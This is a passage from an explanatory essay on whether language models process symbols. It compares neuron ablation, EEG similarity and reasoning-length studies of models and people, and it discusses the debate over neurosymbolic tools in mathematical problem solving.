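Disabling the neurons selected for one formal reasoning task lowered accuracy by 32.0% on other formal reasoning tasks and by 3.0% on the remaining tasks. Disabling language neurons changed accuracy on the reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason, like the two men with aphasia who found rules in lists of numbers. AlKhamissi and colleagues had found instead that a model without its language units cannot do any task that a prompt describes in words. The difference may come from how each team chose its neurons and how many it disabled.

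Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This makes it less likely that the groups merely reflect shared vocabulary.

The comparison with the brain is only approximate. Han and colleagues grouped logic with arithmetic because both supposedly depend on the multiple demand network, but Kean and colleagues found that difficult syllogisms engaged areas outside that network. If that finding is right, the models group tasks that the brain handles at least partly in different areas. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner.

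The small effect across groups is the most useful result for judging when models process symbols. Neurons that matter a great deal for arithmetic, logic or code matter very little when a model has to get a verb or a pronoun right. They are engaged for some inputs and not for others, if being engaged means affecting the output. But the study covered only neurons in feed-forward layers, whereas the evidence for variables in ABA puzzles comes from attention heads.

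All 46 tasks were also short tests with one correct answer, unlike most text. Han and colleagues note that predicting a word near the end of a detective novel can require deduction, an understanding of motives and some physics. The neurons for formal reasoning might therefore contribute to ordinary reading at just those points. The heads that select facts and rules in deductions also matter somewhat for a test of general knowledge, which is slight evidence for this.

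### Models and people on the same patterns

Researchers can compare models with people working on the same problems instead of searching the models for brain-like parts. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to complete sequences of icons that followed patterns such as ABCDDCBA or ABBACDDC. Eight open models received the same problems with words in place of icons. People averaged 83% correct, and the three largest models scored 75–82%.

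The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and tracked their eyes. They took the 600 milliseconds of EEG that followed each time a participant's gaze settled on an icon, then averaged these segments to get a typical brain response to each of the eight patterns. For the models, they used activations from the layer that best distinguished the patterns.

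An EEG signal and a network layer share no units, so the researchers compared them with similarity analysis. For each of the 28 possible pairs of patterns, they measured how much the two differed, once in the brain data and once in the model. They then correlated the two sets of differences.

For electrodes over the front of the head, the correlation averaged 0.609 across the models. It was 0.162 for activity around the moment of answering and 0.024 for a rest period before each trial. Participants did not know before a trial which pattern was coming, so their brain activity could not reflect it. The low value for rest is therefore a useful check on the method, but it does not show that the brain stops processing symbols at rest.

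Different procedures can also produce a similar geometry. ABCDDCBA reads the same in both directions, whereas ABBACDDC consists of two shorter sequences that each do. One system might detect this symmetry, another might measure the distance between repeated items, and a third might count the different items, yet each could treat some of the same patterns as alike. With only eight patterns, many such procedures would produce roughly the right similarities.

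A model could also have difficulty with the same patterns as people without being as accurate as they were. Phi-4 solved only 32% of the problems, but the difficulty it had with each pattern correlated at 0.78 with the difficulty people had. Llama-3.3-70B was among the most accurate models, but its correlation was 0.42.

An earlier abstract of *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, for the 2026 ICLR conference, suggested that models might mirror the brain's mechanisms for abstract reasoning. The current version explicitly leaves open whether people and models reason in the same way. To test whether they do, researchers would need to change a representation in the model and check whether the resulting errors match those people make.

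### Longer thinking on harder problems

Reasoning models are language models that developers train, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write out a chain of steps before answering. A 2025 study led by Evelina Fedorenko at MIT, with Andrea Gregor de Varda, compared these models with people on seven types of problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that the researchers timed people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted reasoning tokens instead, because a model's running time depends mostly on hardware.

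The models wrote more on problems that took people longer. This was also true across types of problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the least writing, while both measures were highest for the ARC challenge, which involves inferring how a coloured grid changes and applying the change to another grid. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of some observations.

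This is the clearest case of a model doing more when a task calls for it. But it is weak evidence that the model does what a person does, because larger problems take longer with almost any method. Adding by columns and counting up one at a time both take longer for 345 + 612 than for 3 + 6.

Finer comparisons can distinguish adding by columns from counting up. Adding by columns takes about as long for 345 + 112 as for 345 + 612, since neither sum involves a carry, but counting up from 345 takes more than five times as long for the second. If people and models slowed down on the same problems when the problems were of equal size, a shared procedure would become more plausible. Researchers would still have to look inside the model to confirm it. Fedorenko and de Varda don't claim that the models recreate human intelligence, but they want to know whether models represent the problems as brains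 do.

### What writing the steps down changes

Written reasoning is symbol processing in a plain sense, since the model produces discrete marks and later reads them back. In a 1986 proposal, Rumelhart and his co-authors described people using pencil and paper in the same terms. When a model writes "1" for a carry, it reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to one token from a fixed vocabulary. This removes any error in the vector that is too small to make the model choose the wrong token. Smolensky and colleagues' compiled network removed small errors in a similar way, by resetting each variable to an exact value after every layer. A network whose internal symbols are only approximate might therefore follow an exact procedure in writing, if each step is easy enough.

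That depends on whether the model uses what it writes. De Varda observes that the written reasoning often contains mistakes or nonsense even when the answer is right, and infers that the computation probably happens in an abstract internal form. This is a good reason not to treat the text as a record of the computation, but it doesn't show that the text is unused, because a model could ignore the bad lines and rely on the good ones. The model can also use attention to read the vectors computed at each written token, which may hold more information than the token itself.

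Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by editing the model's text. If a model has written that the units of 27 + 64 make 11 and that it carries a 1, they could change the carried 1 to a 0 and let the model continue. A model that relies on its written steps should answer 81. If it still answers 91, it has either corrected the mistake or worked out the sum without relying on those steps. Testing longer sums that the model can't do in one step would help distinguish these two explanations.

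### Tools outside the network

Many current systems can also run programs. Marcus argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that recent gains come from adding symbolic tools of this kind. He says companies that had long dismissed neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs, ended up building it. Belle and Marcus make the case at more length in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, arguing that larger networks alone still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols.

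Other researchers disagree. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". It also reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers the neurosymbolic approach incompatible with how networks learn.

The best example for Marcus's critics comes from mathematics, where Lampinen's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* compares two systems for solving olympiad problems. The 2024 system worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a language model then guided a search through possible steps. The 2025 system was more successful, and it needed neither the hand translation nor the guided search.

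Since then, general-purpose models have settled open research problems. Besides the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Lampinen cites the refutation of the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for about 80 years. It concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given size in the plane. He notes that nobody designed these models specifically for mathematics.

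The olympiad comparison does not isolate the effect of the formal language, because the two systems were a year apart and presumably also differed in their underlying models and training. Lampinen also accepts that the models that produced the research results probably wrote equations or programs, and may have used software to check their work. He argues that this matters no more than when a mathematician does the same, because the tool does not decide what is worth trying.

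Marcus and Lampinen disagree less about the facts than about whether the model or its symbolic tools deserve the credit. A fair test would give the same model the same problems with and without its tools. Bie and colleagues' results on long sums come close to such a test, since the only model that did not get much worse as the numbers grew could run code. Marcus is right that the symbolic tool makes the difference in long, exact calculations, but the olympiad result suggests that finding a proof depends on it much less.

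Neither case shows whether the network itself uses variables. A Lean proof is correct if it passes the checker, however the model found it, and a program returns the right sum regardless of the activations in the model that called it. The interpreter that runs the program, however, is a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense, and unlike an attention head, it is active only when a task calls for it.
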